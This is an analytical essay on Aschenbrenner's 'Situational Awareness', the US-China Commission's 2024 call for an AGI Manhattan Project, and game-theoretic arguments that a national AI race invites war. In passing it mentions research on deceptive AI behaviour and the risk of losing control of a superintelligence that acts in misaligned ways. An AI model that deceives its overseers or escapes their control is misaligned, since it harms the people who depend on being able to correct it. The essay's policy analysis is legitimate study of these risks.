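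Aschenbrenner suggests that a government following his advice might need to delay for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make its systems safe. But he also tells that government that a lead of a few months could decide a war. Officials who believed him would find it very hard to wait unless they were certain they were far ahead. He admits he is not confident that a government project would handle such decisions competently, and he prefers one mainly because he trusts the labs even less. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a 2026 assessment of his forecasts, argues that later research on deceptive behaviour in AI systems has weakened the case for his technical optimism.

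### The forecasts two years later

Kannegieter (2024) made the most detailed early criticism of Aschenbrenner's timeline in *AI Timelines and National Security*, an article for the national security publication Lawfare. Kannegieter, who worked at a company that develops AI for farm machinery, thought the prediction of AGI by 2027 rested on several "leaps of faith". He rejected the comparison between GPT-4 and a high-school student because a student can do many jobs that the model could not, and a student does not invent court cases for a legal brief. He also expected high-quality public training data to run short around 2028, and noted that Aschenbrenner used the word "hallucination", the term for a model's confident fabrications, only once in 165 pages.

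Kannegieter's main objection was that language models could not reason. He cited as evidence the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles on which the best model scored 43 percent in July 2024, while people averaged 84. But the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, later reported in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) that Anthropic's model of that name had scored 97.5 percent on the original version. Kannegieter had written that none of the obstacles was inherently unsolvable, but he expected them to take longer to overcome.

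Progress on automated research has been closer to Aschenbrenner's timetable than to his critic's. He had predicted that 2026 or 2027 would bring something like an automated engineer with blind spots. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurement, it had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both resulting studies. This looks a lot like an engineer with blind spots, and it is well short of 100 million automated researchers.

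His political forecasts have done worse. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* rates his predictions about computing and energy above those about governments and alliances, and cites looser export controls and commercial deals as the opposite of the security response he expected. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *How did Leopold do*, a commenter thought Chinese companies had become much more competitive but saw little or no sign of the huge state effort he had told Americans to assume. In early October 2026 the leading American labs were still separate private companies, but his deadlines for AGI and the government project had not yet passed.

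Kannegieter also argued that even if Aschenbrenner's timeline was right and AGI was three years away, there would not be enough time to develop new safety methods. Aschenbrenner's optimism depends on alignment research, and a shorter timeline leaves less time to do it.

### Did the essay help create the race?

Kannegieter also warned that leaders who believed the nation's survival would be decided within a few years could justify almost anything. He pointed to the red scares of the Cold War and the domino theory that helped lead the United States into Vietnam. Scholars of international relations call presenting an issue as a threat to survival "securitization". A former strategist in the effective altruism movement told Fortune that talk of a "race to AGI" becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy. If Americans act as if China is already making an all-out effort, they give China a reason to begin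 one.

Aschenbrenner declined to comment for the Fortune profile, but *Situational Awareness* contains most of a reply. He writes that his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive". He expects each year's advances to make the value of AGI more obvious and governments to react, whatever anyone in San Francisco has written. On this view, keeping quiet would only make them react later and with less preparation.

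He would also deny that restraint was an option. In his view, any government that took the risks of superintelligence seriously would also see that falling behind could be permanent, so each side would be tempted to break a treaty in secret. He contrasts this with the arms control of the 1980s, when the United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of warheads and cheating would have gained either side little. He prefers to offer China a deal once it is clear that America will win, when China could not hope for a better outcome.

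The first part of this reply does not fit the rest of what he wrote. The chapter "The Free World Must Prevail" contains plenty of advice. He also says that the government project will begin at some point and that earlier would be better, so he was trying to bring it forward. Even if a race was bound to happen eventually, an essay that started it two years early would have mattered, especially if those years were needed for safety research.

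Aschenbrenner expected governments to start considering an AGI Manhattan Project in about 2026 or 2027, after AI had frightened people. The Commission proposed one in November 2024, before any such shock. His account of what makes governments take AGI seriously was therefore wrong in at least one case. Either rivalry and steady progress alone can lead to such a proposal, or essays like his had more effect than he thought warnings could have.

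### Readers in public and in private

On 23 June 2024, less than three weeks after the essay came out, Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) listed ten takeaways and described the essay as speculative but a useful summary of what senior people in Silicon Valley were saying to one another. By August, Lawfare had published Kannegieter's article, which he addressed partly to policymakers who had to assess the argument.

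The best-known reader was Ivanka Trump, who praised the essay on social media. She had been an adviser in her father's first administration but held no office in 2024. Her post is good evidence that the essay had reached the Trump family, but it does not show whether she discussed it with her father or whether he would have needed persuading.

Fortune goes further and reports that policymakers and national security officials circulated the essay eagerly, and that Aschenbrenner now holds private discussions with policymakers, but it names none of them. The sources it lists are Aschenbrenner's friends, former colleagues and acquaintances, along with investors and Silicon Valley insiders. They may well have known what officials were reading, but their accounts are second-hand and do not show what any official thought of the essay or did because of it.

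There is much better evidence that Aschenbrenner influenced investors. Graham Duncan, a veteran hedge fund investor, told Fortune that he found the essay provocative, and he invested his own money in Aschenbrenner's fund and became an adviser to it. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025 and technology shares fell, one large fund reportedly held on to its shares after an analyst said, "Leopold says it's fine." These investors made decisions partly because of what Aschenbrenner thought, and the profile describes no official whose decisions he so clearly influenced.

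People who worry about AI risk also read the essay, and many felt betrayed. A former OpenAI governance researcher told Fortune that some of them "basically think he sold out". Others agreed with most of Aschenbrenner's predictions and were glad someone had publicised them. A specialist in AI governance said Aschenbrenner had taken what was already common wisdom inside the leading labs and made it easy to consume. If so, officials who talked to those labs could have picked up the same ideas without reading the essay, which makes its influence harder to isolate.

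*America's Superintelligence Project* calls the essay influential, credits it with bringing the idea of a Manhattan Project for superintelligence into the mainstream, and cites the Commission's recommendation as one of the growing calls for government involvement. This is a reasonable description of the public debate, but it does not establish that the commissioners took the idea from Aschenbrenner.

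Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, told Fortune that when he read the essay, he imagined a general or national security official deciding that it required action. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and the Trump officials David Sacks and Michael Kratsios already wanted AI to advance quickly, and Aaronson now fears that people with such views will use the essay to argue for beating China at all costs, even if Aschenbrenner himself does not believe that. Such readers could quote Aschenbrenner, a former alignment researcher, in support of a policy they already favored and leave out the chapter in which he explains why he is scared.

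## The Commission's 2024 call for an AGI Manhattan Project

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) proposed a government AGI programme on 19 November 2024, two weeks after Donald Trump won his second term. Congress created the Commission in 2000, while debating China's entry into the World Trade Organization, to monitor how trade with China affects national security. Its 12 members hold hearings, receive classified briefings and send Congress an annual report. Their recommendations are only advisory.

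Congress sometimes takes up the Commission's ideas. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who suggested the AGI programme, said in ChinaTalk's podcast interview *The China Commission's Report* that the Commission came up with the idea for the BIOSECURE Act, a bill aimed at Chinese biotechnology companies. He called the daily crises that occupy legislators "the alligators closest to the boat", and said commissioners should look at problems that haven't made headlines yet. A recommendation can therefore have an effect without becoming law, if it gets legislators used to an idea.

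### What the commissioners asked for

USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) made 32 recommendations and listed ten as the most important. The first was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The second was to end the rule that let goods worth less than $800 enter the country duty-free.

The commissioners described AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and added that these would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". This definition is odd because a system can be as good as people at everything without surpassing the best of them at anything. Surpassing the best people at every task is close to what most writers call superintelligence. An official in charge of the programme would not know which of the two to aim for. The commissioners also told Congress to acquire AGI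 without estimating how likely it was, a question senators had still been asking six months earlier.

The Commission suggested that Congress fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies and let the executive branch sign them. Agencies mostly depend on money that Congress grants one year at a time, so they find it hard to promise a company about to build a data centre that they will still be customers in five years.

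The Commission also recommended that Congress direct the secretary of defense to give a DX rating to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". The Defense Production Act lets the government put its orders ahead of private ones, and DX is the higher of its two priority ratings. If Nvidia had promised its next 50,000 chips to a cloud company and then received a DX-rated order for them, the cloud company would have to wait. Contractors pass the rating on to their suppliers, so an AI company working for the programme could also get its chips before a competitor outside it.

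Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later worked on AI in Trump's White House, assessed the rating's reach in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He thought it would put the government first in line for new chips and those already running in American data centres, for the models of any company doing AGI research, for the services of firms that prepare training data, and for industrial electrical transformers. The government could not seize private property, but Ball thought the rating would come close to giving it command over any resource it considered necessary for AGI, at a cost that might reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

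Matheny and President Biden had turned to the same law to make companies report their largest training runs, but the commissioners wanted to use it to speed up AGI development. In their recommendation, they did not ask for safety testing or research on how to control AGI, and they specified no budget, timetable or director.

All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report. Because they voted on the whole document, a member with doubts about the AGI recommendation could have accepted it for the sake of the other 31. According to the accompanying letter, however, the commissioners also agreed on which ten recommendations mattered most. At the very least, none of them objected to a crash programme for AGI strongly enough to vote against a report that put it first.

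### Kuiken's argument for going first

Kuiken told Axios in February 2025 that he had "put this idea on the table", and later said on ChinaTalk that two other commissioners, Cliff Sims and Jacob Helberg, had worked on it with him. Sims had been an aide in the first Trump White House. Helberg was an adviser to Palantir's chief executive and later joined Trump's State Department. Kuiken came from the Democratic side. He had been Senator Schumer's senior national security adviser, and Schumer appointed him to the Commission. He had also spent 12 years with the Senate Armed Services Committee, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Inside the 2025 US-China Economic and Security Commission Report* (2025).

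He told his fellow commissioners to assume that China could surprise them at any time with how advanced it was and how fast it was moving. He said it would be safer to start a "strategic North Star project" early than to wait for the intelligence agencies to announce that China was further ahead than anyone had thought.

This argument has some force, because a government that waits for proof of a secret programme may get it too late. But it applies equally to any technology where China might have made hidden progress. It also makes the lack of evidence for a Chinese AGI programme irrelevant, since Kuiken was asking his colleagues to act before they had any. To explain why AGI in particular deserved a Manhattan Project, he needed to show that coming second would be unusually bad.

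Kuiken said at a hearing on the report that the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage" if China reached AGI first (The Washington Times, 2024). He did not explain in these public remarks why the disadvantage would last. Aschenbrenner states the premise about as strongly but argues for it at length.

Helberg made a milder claim to Reuters, saying that the first countries to exploit a period of rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. The National Security Commission on AI would have agreed with this in 2021. The claim applies to steam engines as much as to AGI, and it doesn't rule out the second-place country catching up.

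Axios also asked Kuiken how he had taken into account some people's concern that AGI could be dangerous because humans could lose control of it, and whether he thought the concern was real. He answered that he would rather the US government had the capability, and would take American democracy over the Chinese government "any day of the week". He then said there were "definitely risks along the way" and that people would have to confront them.

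The reporter had asked what would happen if no government could control AGI, but Kuiken's first answer was about which government should own it. Democratic ownership would not help if the government could not control the system. Kuiken put off the problem of control. He did not deny the danger or say, as Aschenbrenner does, that researchers could solve the problem if they had enough time. His answer also doesn't show whether he had thought about loss of control when he wrote the recommendation or only when a journalist raised it three months later.

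Randall Schriver, the Commission's vice chair, expressed a similar view in the same interview. He did not think the new administration was "completely allergic" to regulating AI as things developed, so the lack of rules did not worry him yet. He would worry more if the United States were complacent while China surged ahead.

The commissioners could have found people in the government who took loss of control seriously. One was Edmon Begoli, who directed the AI security centre that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee had opened in 2023. The laboratory grew out of the original Manhattan Project. Begoli told The Washington Times that he was studying existential risks from AI. He was less afraid of a machine that wanted to kill people than of one that is "so good at doing what it does" that it hurts them because it is misaligned.

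### An insertion, and where it might have come from

Ball thought the passage on AGI read like an insertion. As far as he could tell, the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" appeared nowhere else in the report of almost 800 pages, although its third chapter has a detailed section on competition with China in AI. He guessed that some of the report's authors had added the passage to make the idea respectable and see how the public reacted.

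The journalist Garrison Lovely reached a similar conclusion in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published in Obsolete on the day the report came out. He found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the report's 793 pages, all where the commissioners recommend racing to build it. The report's introduction covers China's economy, its arms and its dealings with Russia and Iran, but mentions AI only once, in a list of industries that China hopes to dominate.

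Ball's evidence from style is weaker. His example of out-of-place prose was the phrase "usurp the sharpest human minds", which The Washington Times also quotes. The Commission's executive summary and Lovely's quotation have "surpass" instead, perhaps because somebody corrected a slip or because the summary and the full report differed. With "surpass", the sentence is no stranger than many others in government reports.

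Kuiken's later remarks mostly support Ball. The idea came from a commissioner and two colleagues, and nobody has described it as the result of staff research. Leland Miller, another commissioner, said on ChinaTalk that staff often push back when the evidence doesn't support something a commissioner wants to write. Staff may have had less to check here, because the passage proposes a policy and asserts almost nothing about China. But Kuiken argued for the idea openly in front of the other commissioners, and they put it first among their recommendations.

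The Commission held a public hearing on emerging technologies in February 2024, four months before *Situational Awareness* appeared. If a witness argued for an AGI programme there, the commissioners heard the idea before Aschenbrenner published it. Neither Ball nor Lovely discusses the hearing. If AGI was a major topic at the hearing, its absence from the chapter on technology is surprising.

Aschenbrenner's essay is the most obvious possible source for the recommendation. The commissioners had four months to read it, since their report is current to 11 October 2024. Both Aschenbrenner and Kuiken wanted a government effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project and told Americans to assume the worst about China's progress, though neither claimed to have found a Chinese programme.

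No known document links the essay to the Commission's text. The recommendation does not cite it, and Kuiken mentions neither the essay nor its author in his interviews with Axios and ChinaTalk. Ball brings up *Situational Awareness*, but only because he thinks it contains a better argument for the proposal than the commissioners gave. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter under *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI* (2024) wrote of crying all day over the news, and added, "And we contributed". The comment shows that at least one person on the forum felt responsible, but it is not evidence of what the commissioners had read.

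There is also a reason to doubt that the Commission worked from Aschenbrenner's essay. He wanted a government project largely because he thought only the state could keep the labs' secrets from Chinese spies. A commission on China would have had every reason to take up that point, but the AGI recommendation doesn't mention it.

The name could have come from people around Trump. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that his allies had drafted an executive order that would launch a series of "Manhattan Projects" for military technology and review regulations they considered burdensome. Sims and Helberg moved in Republican circles and may well have known about the draft, though neither is known to have worked on it. But the draft was about military technology in general, and it would have launched several projects rather than the one the Commission wanted. It also appeared a month after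 *Situational Awareness*, so Trump's allies could themselves have borrowed the name from Aschenbrenner.

Kuiken seems to have seen the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme as interchangeable examples of the government paying companies to do something big. He told Axios that the space race, the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project had all been "contracts with industry". Lovely passes on a remark that it was telling that the commissioners had not called for an "Apollo Project", since Apollo put men on the Moon and the Manhattan Project built a bomb.

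Kuiken's career explains the practical parts of the recommendation better than any essay does. Multiyear contracting authority and DX ratings are defence procurement terms, which he would have known from his 12 years with the Armed Services Committee. His former employer Schumer had also led the Senate's work on AI, so Kuiken had more than one way to come across the term "AGI". By 2025 he was also advising Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project, though this may have come too late to influence the recommendation.

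AI companies may also have influenced the choice of AGI as the goal. When Axios asked what the project would involve, Kuiken began by saying that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed". This is the nearest he has come to explaining why he chose AGI, and he sounds as if he had listened to companies describe their plans. OpenAI had been promising AGI for years. Tong reported for Reuters, in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, that OpenAI had published a proposal for US AI strategy a week before the Commission's report came out, and that it also called for more government money. The proposal came too late to have influenced the commissioners' text, but it shows that the Commission and the largest AI company were asking for similar things at the same time.

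Kuiken most likely took the goal from the companies, the methods from defence law and the name from common usage. Aschenbrenner and the people who were warning about AGI before he wrote may have made people in Washington more receptive to such a proposal. But an official with Kuiken's background could have written the whole recommendation without reading any of them.

### "China is racing towards AGI"

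On the day the report came out, Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" and that it was critical to take the Chinese extremely seriously. He presented the race as a fact, whereas Kuiken had only needed his colleagues to assume that China might be ahead.

Lovely looked in the report for evidence that the Chinese government was trying to build AGI and found none, though the commissioners do describe China's wish to lead the world in AI and to protect its AI industry from American restrictions. He did not claim to know that China wasn't trying to build AGI, but he asked why, if there was good evidence for Helberg's statement, the 793-page report didn't include it. He asked Helberg for comment and got no reply.

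Lovely then examined China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, which sets a target of one trillion yuan for the value of the Chinese AI industry that year. He found the target only slightly more ambitious than market forecasts for China. He thought it was the kind of goal a government sets for an important industry, and much too small for a technology that some forecasters think could more than double income per head in a single year.

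This is a reasonable reading of a seven-year-old document, but the document can't show what Chinese leaders wanted in 2024. Experts who have looked at more recent evidence do not all agree with Helberg. Chan (2026) told a House committee in April 2026 that AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*).

Lovely also found technical mistakes in the report. It refers several times to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and calls OpenAI a "closed model" when it is a company. These errors suggest that nobody with much knowledge of AI had checked the text, though they aren't evidence about China. The lack of checking matters more because the report calls for unlimited spending to build AGI.

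He compared the claim about China with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. American politicians and defence officials warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. Their warning helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and justified a large military build-up. New intelligence then showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles, while the Americans had dozens.

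Kuiken could answer that the missile gap was an overestimate, and that intelligence agencies can also underestimate a rival. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, years earlier than the CIA had thought most likely. Preparing for both mistakes would make sense if they were equally harmful, but overestimating China could do more than waste money, since it might provoke China into starting the programme that the commissioners had assumed it already had.

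In a comment that Lovely reprinted with his article, the essayist Gwern Branwen asked what would happen if the United States got AGI a year before China. He expected Chinese leaders to realize they had made a terrible mistake and commit everything to catching up. The United States would then have a year in which to attack Chinese laboratories, buy the Chinese off or simply enjoy faster growth, and he doubted that supporters of a race had chosen among these options. The commissioners had not said which they preferred. For the loser to face the "perpetual" disadvantage Kuiken described, the winner would have to make its lead permanent, and if the loser were China, that could mean war.

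Ball had different objections, most of which would apply even if Helberg was right about China. He asked how anyone knew that large general-purpose models would provide a decisive military advantage. Many of the military uses in the Commission's report, such as autonomous drones and better target recognition, probably don't depend on such models. AGI might turn out to be more like electricity or the computer, which every modern army needs but none considers its most fearsome weapon. In that case, a Manhattan Project would be a strange way to develop it.

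Ball also doubted that the United States would win a race run by governments. He quoted Dylan Patel, a chip industry analyst, who thought China could build a one-gigawatt data centre in six months and fill it with a million Nvidia chips if the state decided to bring them all together. China had not decided to do so, but an American crash programme might persuade it to, and Ball thought the Chinese system could have the advantage in such a contest.

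He also asked who would lead the project and whether the government would merge the leading AI companies while its own lawyers were trying to break up Google. Many researchers at those companies are not US citizens, and he asked whether they could take part. Kuiken's only answer so far is his remark to Axios that the commissioners had "sort of left that to the executive branch".

Ball's technical doubts have not held up as well. He expected the next generation of large models to disappoint and wondered whether anyone would need data centres costing $100 billion. Models have since improved a great deal, and companies have kept building data centres. This is a reason to take AGI seriously, but it weakens the case for a state programme. When Kuiken said on ChinaTalk that the Commission had been "way ahead of the curve" on AGI, the host, Jordan Schneider, replied that government action had not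 been necessary because global capitalism had supplied a few trillion dollars.

### Quantum computing in 2025

A year later, the commissioners' new first priority was for Congress to combine the offices that run export controls and sanctions into one agency, according to USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025). The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress* describes that year's ten main recommendations. None of the nine public ones calls for an AGI programme. The tenth is in a classified annex and concerns competition with China in advanced technology. Schneider asked Kuiken, half joking, whether it was another Manhattan Project. Kuiken told him to look at the annex, then brought up the previous year's AGI recommendation. The commissioners may have dropped the idea or continued it in secret.

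The commissioners publicly turned to quantum computers, which use the behaviour of matter at very small scales to do certain calculations far faster than ordinary machines. They called for a national goal of "Quantum First" by 2030 and warned that if China gained the first-mover advantage, the strategic consequences could be irreversible. According to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025), they also wrote that whoever leads in quantum technology and AI "will control the encryption of the digital economy".

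The commissioners made the same argument for quantum computing that Kuiken had made for AGI, including the claim that the loser might never recover. Quantum computing comes without extinction warnings, so this is good evidence that the commissioners did not need such warnings to believe in a race that only one country could win.

The commissioners' argument has some basis in the case of quantum computing. A large enough machine could break much of the encryption that protects bank transfers and military messages, so the first country to own one could read its rivals' secret communications. But governments and companies can switch to newer encryption that resists such machines, so the advantage would probably shrink with time. A reader who commented on the ChinaTalk interview quoted Scott Aaronson, who is best known for his work on quantum computing. Aaronson lists few known uses for the machines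 besides code-breaking, simulating physics and chemistry, and modest gains in optimisation and machine learning. If the commissioners saw an irreversible advantage in a technology with so few known uses, they were probably easily persuaded.

Miller gave an even broader version on ChinaTalk, where he said his nightmare was that China would be first to break encryption with a quantum computer, achieve AGI or make some other enormous breakthrough, such as curing cancer with AI. Schneider replied that China would deserve credit for curing cancer. Miller agreed that everyone wants a cure but did not want China to control the supply. His concern about AGI is likewise that China might control it.

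The comparison can prove only so much, because the commissioners wrote about quantum computing a year after AGI and may have reused an argument they first learned from the AI debate. They also asked for less. In the public text, "Quantum First" was a national goal with funding but without the Manhattan Project label, and it came well below the top of the list. AGI seemed more urgent to them in 2024, possibly because of the warnings, but AI was also a far larger industry, with products the commissioners could try and companies that promised AGI within a few years.

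### AGI in the Commission's work of 2026

In March 2026 the Commission's staff repeated the 2024 definition of AGI in a list of key concepts in USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper on China's use of open AI models, which anyone can download and run. But the paper's argument points away from a race to AGI. *Two Loops* argues that Chinese manufacturers gain an advantage by using AI in their factories, collecting data from the machines and using the data to improve the AI. Because open models need less computing power to run, this could continue even if American controls kept the best training chips out of China. A country that leads in this way has to keep its factories ahead year after year.

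Kuiken's priorities also changed. In August the Commission published a report on how China treats data as a national asset. According to the report, American AI companies had nearly used up the open internet for training data, while China was gathering records from factories and other businesses that web scrapers could not collect. In *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), the Chinese news site 观察者网 relayed a Reuters interview in which Kuiken said Congress should adopt a national data strategy. He called this the Commission's most important recommendation.

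The next annual report, published on 18 November 2026, does not appear to renew the call. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) summarises the recommendations without mentioning AGI or a Manhattan Project, and a renewed call for a crash programme would have been hard for a reporter to overlook. The chapter titles in USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) refer to data and to China's attempt to control every layer of AI technology, from chips to models. None mentions AGI, but this is weak evidence because the 2024 chapter titles did not mention it either. The full report may still discuss AGI.

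According to Radio Free Asia, the commissioners wanted independent security checks on Chinese open models before anyone in the United States could use them for critical infrastructure, national security or sensitive personal data. They also wanted companies that export advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales would not use up manufacturing capacity that American buyers needed. UA.News' *US Commission* (2026), which relays a CNBC story, adds that the commissioners accused the Chinese military of seeking Nvidia's best chips and thought China was still well behind in computing power.

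American officials had these concerns about chips, spying and military strength before anyone proposed an AGI programme. The proposal disappeared even though two of its supporters, Schriver and Kuiken, were by then the Commission's chair and vice chair.

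## Risk researchers' arguments against a national race

Dean Ball and other critics of the Commission doubted that AGI would decide a war, or that China was trying to build it. In December 2024, a month after the proposal, Katzke and Futerman published *The Manhattan Trap*. They "assume (but do not argue for)" the beliefs that make a race seem necessary to its supporters: that superintelligence would let the first country to build it overpower every other military, and that governments know this and care above all about their own survival. They then try to show that anyone who accepts these beliefs should want to avoid a race.

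### Why a decisive weapon invites an attack

Nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because each could retaliate. In a 1990 joint statement, the United States and the Soviet Union favoured weapons that could survive a first strike, so that neither side would be tempted to attack first. A superintelligence that could disarm a nuclear power would remove this deterrent. Katzke and Futerman argue that if Chinese leaders thought the United States was about to build one, they would have reason to attack its data centres and chip factories while they still could.

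A government that fell behind in the race and attacked its rival would risk nuclear retaliation, but it might expect to keep the conflict small by using cyberattacks or conventional missiles. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which players who had fallen behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict. This is weak evidence of what a government would do, because players don't have to face the consequences.

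American writers have also given China reasons to worry. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in October 2024 that a coalition of democracies should use AI to gain "robust military superiority", which he hoped might lead to an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, leaving the United States without a military equal.

China could also try to steal the technology. Soviet spies obtained secrets from the original Manhattan Project, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that a new one could keep spies out. Very strict security might deter the best researchers, and moving all the work to one guarded site would give an enemy a single target. The United States would gain little by racing if theft let China keep pace, but security that prevented theft would give China more reason to attack.

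Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. China might not have realised what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing. The United States might hide its progress, which would be hard because satellites and spies can observe data centres, power use and the movements of researchers. Or China might hold off from war because it expected to win the race. The race would then be very close, and the United States would lack the comfortable lead that Aschenbrenner wants it to use for safety work.

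Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, are less sure that a race would provoke a deliberate attack. They expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have some experience of it. They also find it hard to imagine a government going to war with a nuclear power to stop computer work that looks harmless. An obvious intelligence explosion could change that, since the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

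Risk researchers also think a race could lead to war by accident. AI systems are harder to count than missiles, so both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win. A government that feared losing its nuclear deterrent, even mistakenly, might fire too quickly. Many of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, which China claims and where a war could break out even without a race. The United States could also avoid a war but lose the race.

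### If the United States wins

Katzke and Futerman think the sudden jump in ability that would make a superintelligence decisive would also make it harder to control, though they take no position on how likely people are to lose control of it. Methods for controlling one generation of AI might fail on the next, and there would be little time to invent new ones. A race would make this worse by moving money and researchers from work on control to work on capability.

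This argument doesn't refute the view that control is easy. A sudden jump is more dangerous than a gradual one, but the danger might still be small if it was tiny to begin with.

Katzke and Futerman then consider who would hold power if the AI could be controlled. An AI that could defeat China's armed forces would also give the few people in charge of it a decisive advantage over everyone else in America, including Congress and the courts, and those few could stage a coup. Katzke and Futerman agree with Aschenbrenner that a democratic America would be a better dominant power than China, but they doubt that America would remain democratic.

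One safeguard would be an AI that refuses unconstitutional orders, as soldiers should refuse illegal ones. Engineers couldn't build this alone, because somebody would have to decide which orders it should refuse, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that a secret crash programme would leave time for that decision. The government's checks and balances, which Aschenbrenner trusts to restrain a public project, were designed for officials who need the cooperation of thousands of other people. A superintelligence might let officials act without that cooperation.

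### Whether both sides would hold back

A supporter of racing could accept all this and still say that China will race whatever the United States does. The two countries would then be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing regardless of the other's choice, although both would be better off if neither raced.

Katzke and Futerman call the race to AGI a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same, and races only because it fears that the other will. In their example, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read by the usual convention, their published table swaps the 2 and the 0, but the text makes the intended order clear.) A lone racer gets much less than 10 because it risks war, loss of control and the end of its own democracy. With these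 numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too.

Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing is the rational choice. In it, the United States believes it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and that if it doesn't, there is a 20 percent chance that China will. A government that considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction will build it. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view of the atomic bomb, saying it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending the human race. Katzke and Futerman don't expect governments to be so selfless. They want a treaty that would reduce the chance that China builds a superintelligence.

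Arms treaties are rare partly because inspectors who check for forbidden weapons may also discover other military secrets. Agreements work best when a weapon is easy to distinguish from civilian technology and has little to do with the rest of the economy. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, since it would need huge data centres that a rival could see without sending inspectors. They admit this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or use far less computing power.

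Companies already use very large data centres to train and run commercial AI, and a superintelligence might emerge from that work without any separate project for a rival to notice. Treaty inspectors would have to know what a company was training as well as where. Rendall and colleagues also expect that better algorithms will eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. A treaty might therefore allow several years for safety research, but it would be unlikely to work forever.

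### An illustrative calculation

The following example uses invented numbers to show how much depends on the control claim. The table gives one country's payoffs.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Country holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Country races | 5 − 10*q* | 1 |

Here *q* is the chance of losing control of the superintelligence. A lone racer gets 5 if it keeps control and −5 if it doesn't, which averages out at 5 − 10*q*. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, the expected payoffs are:

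- holding back: 4*p*
- racing: *p*(5 − 10*q*) + (1 − *p*)

Holding back is at least as good when *p* ≥ 1/(10*q*).

If *q* is 0, racing is better by one point, however trustworthy the rival is. If *q* is 0.1, holding back breaks even only if the rival is certain to do the same. The chance of the rival holding back that is needed to break even falls to 50 percent when *q* is 0.2 and to 20 percent when *q* is 0.5.

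The value of *q* also determines whether the countries face a prisoner's dilemma (below 0.1) or a trust dilemma (above 0.1). So two officials who agree about the value of superintelligence and China's intentions can still disagree about a treaty if one takes loss of control more seriously.

An official who accepts the power claim but discounts the control claim will put *q* near zero, and so will reject a treaty even if he is sure that China would keep it. A warning of a 5 percent danger wouldn't change his mind, although it might if he thought losing control was much worse than it is in the example. If losing control took away 100 points instead of 5, a 1 percent chance of it would be enough to make racing alone worse than mutual restraint.

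Other officials might consider a Chinese victory as bad as losing control. If both outcomes score 0, the condition becomes *p* ≥ 1/(5*q*), and even with a 20 percent chance of losing control, the official has to be certain that China will hold back. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recalled the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warned that officials might think this way, tolerating a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind a rival.

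The example leaves out the danger of losing control when the rival also races. The condition depends only on how much better it is to join a race than to be the one country that stays out, so it stays the same if the danger makes both outcomes equally worse. If a two-sided race makes losing control more likely, because both countries hurry, holding back becomes easier to justify.

### Deterrence by sabotage

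*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) had authors who were harder for Washington to ignore than most risk researchers. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 extinction statement. Eric Schmidt had chaired the National Security Commission on AI. Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, a company that works for the US military. The paper's argument against a Manhattan Project is close to Katzke and Futerman's, but the two papers aren't fully independent, since Hendrycks and colleagues thank Katzke for contributing to the draft.

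Hendrycks and colleagues think that supporters of a national AGI project overlook China's ability to respond. They argue that China would try to stop the project if it expected the result to be American domination or an AI that nobody could control. In Semafor's (2025) summary, they compare AGI to nuclear weapons, over which countries do not seek a monopoly.

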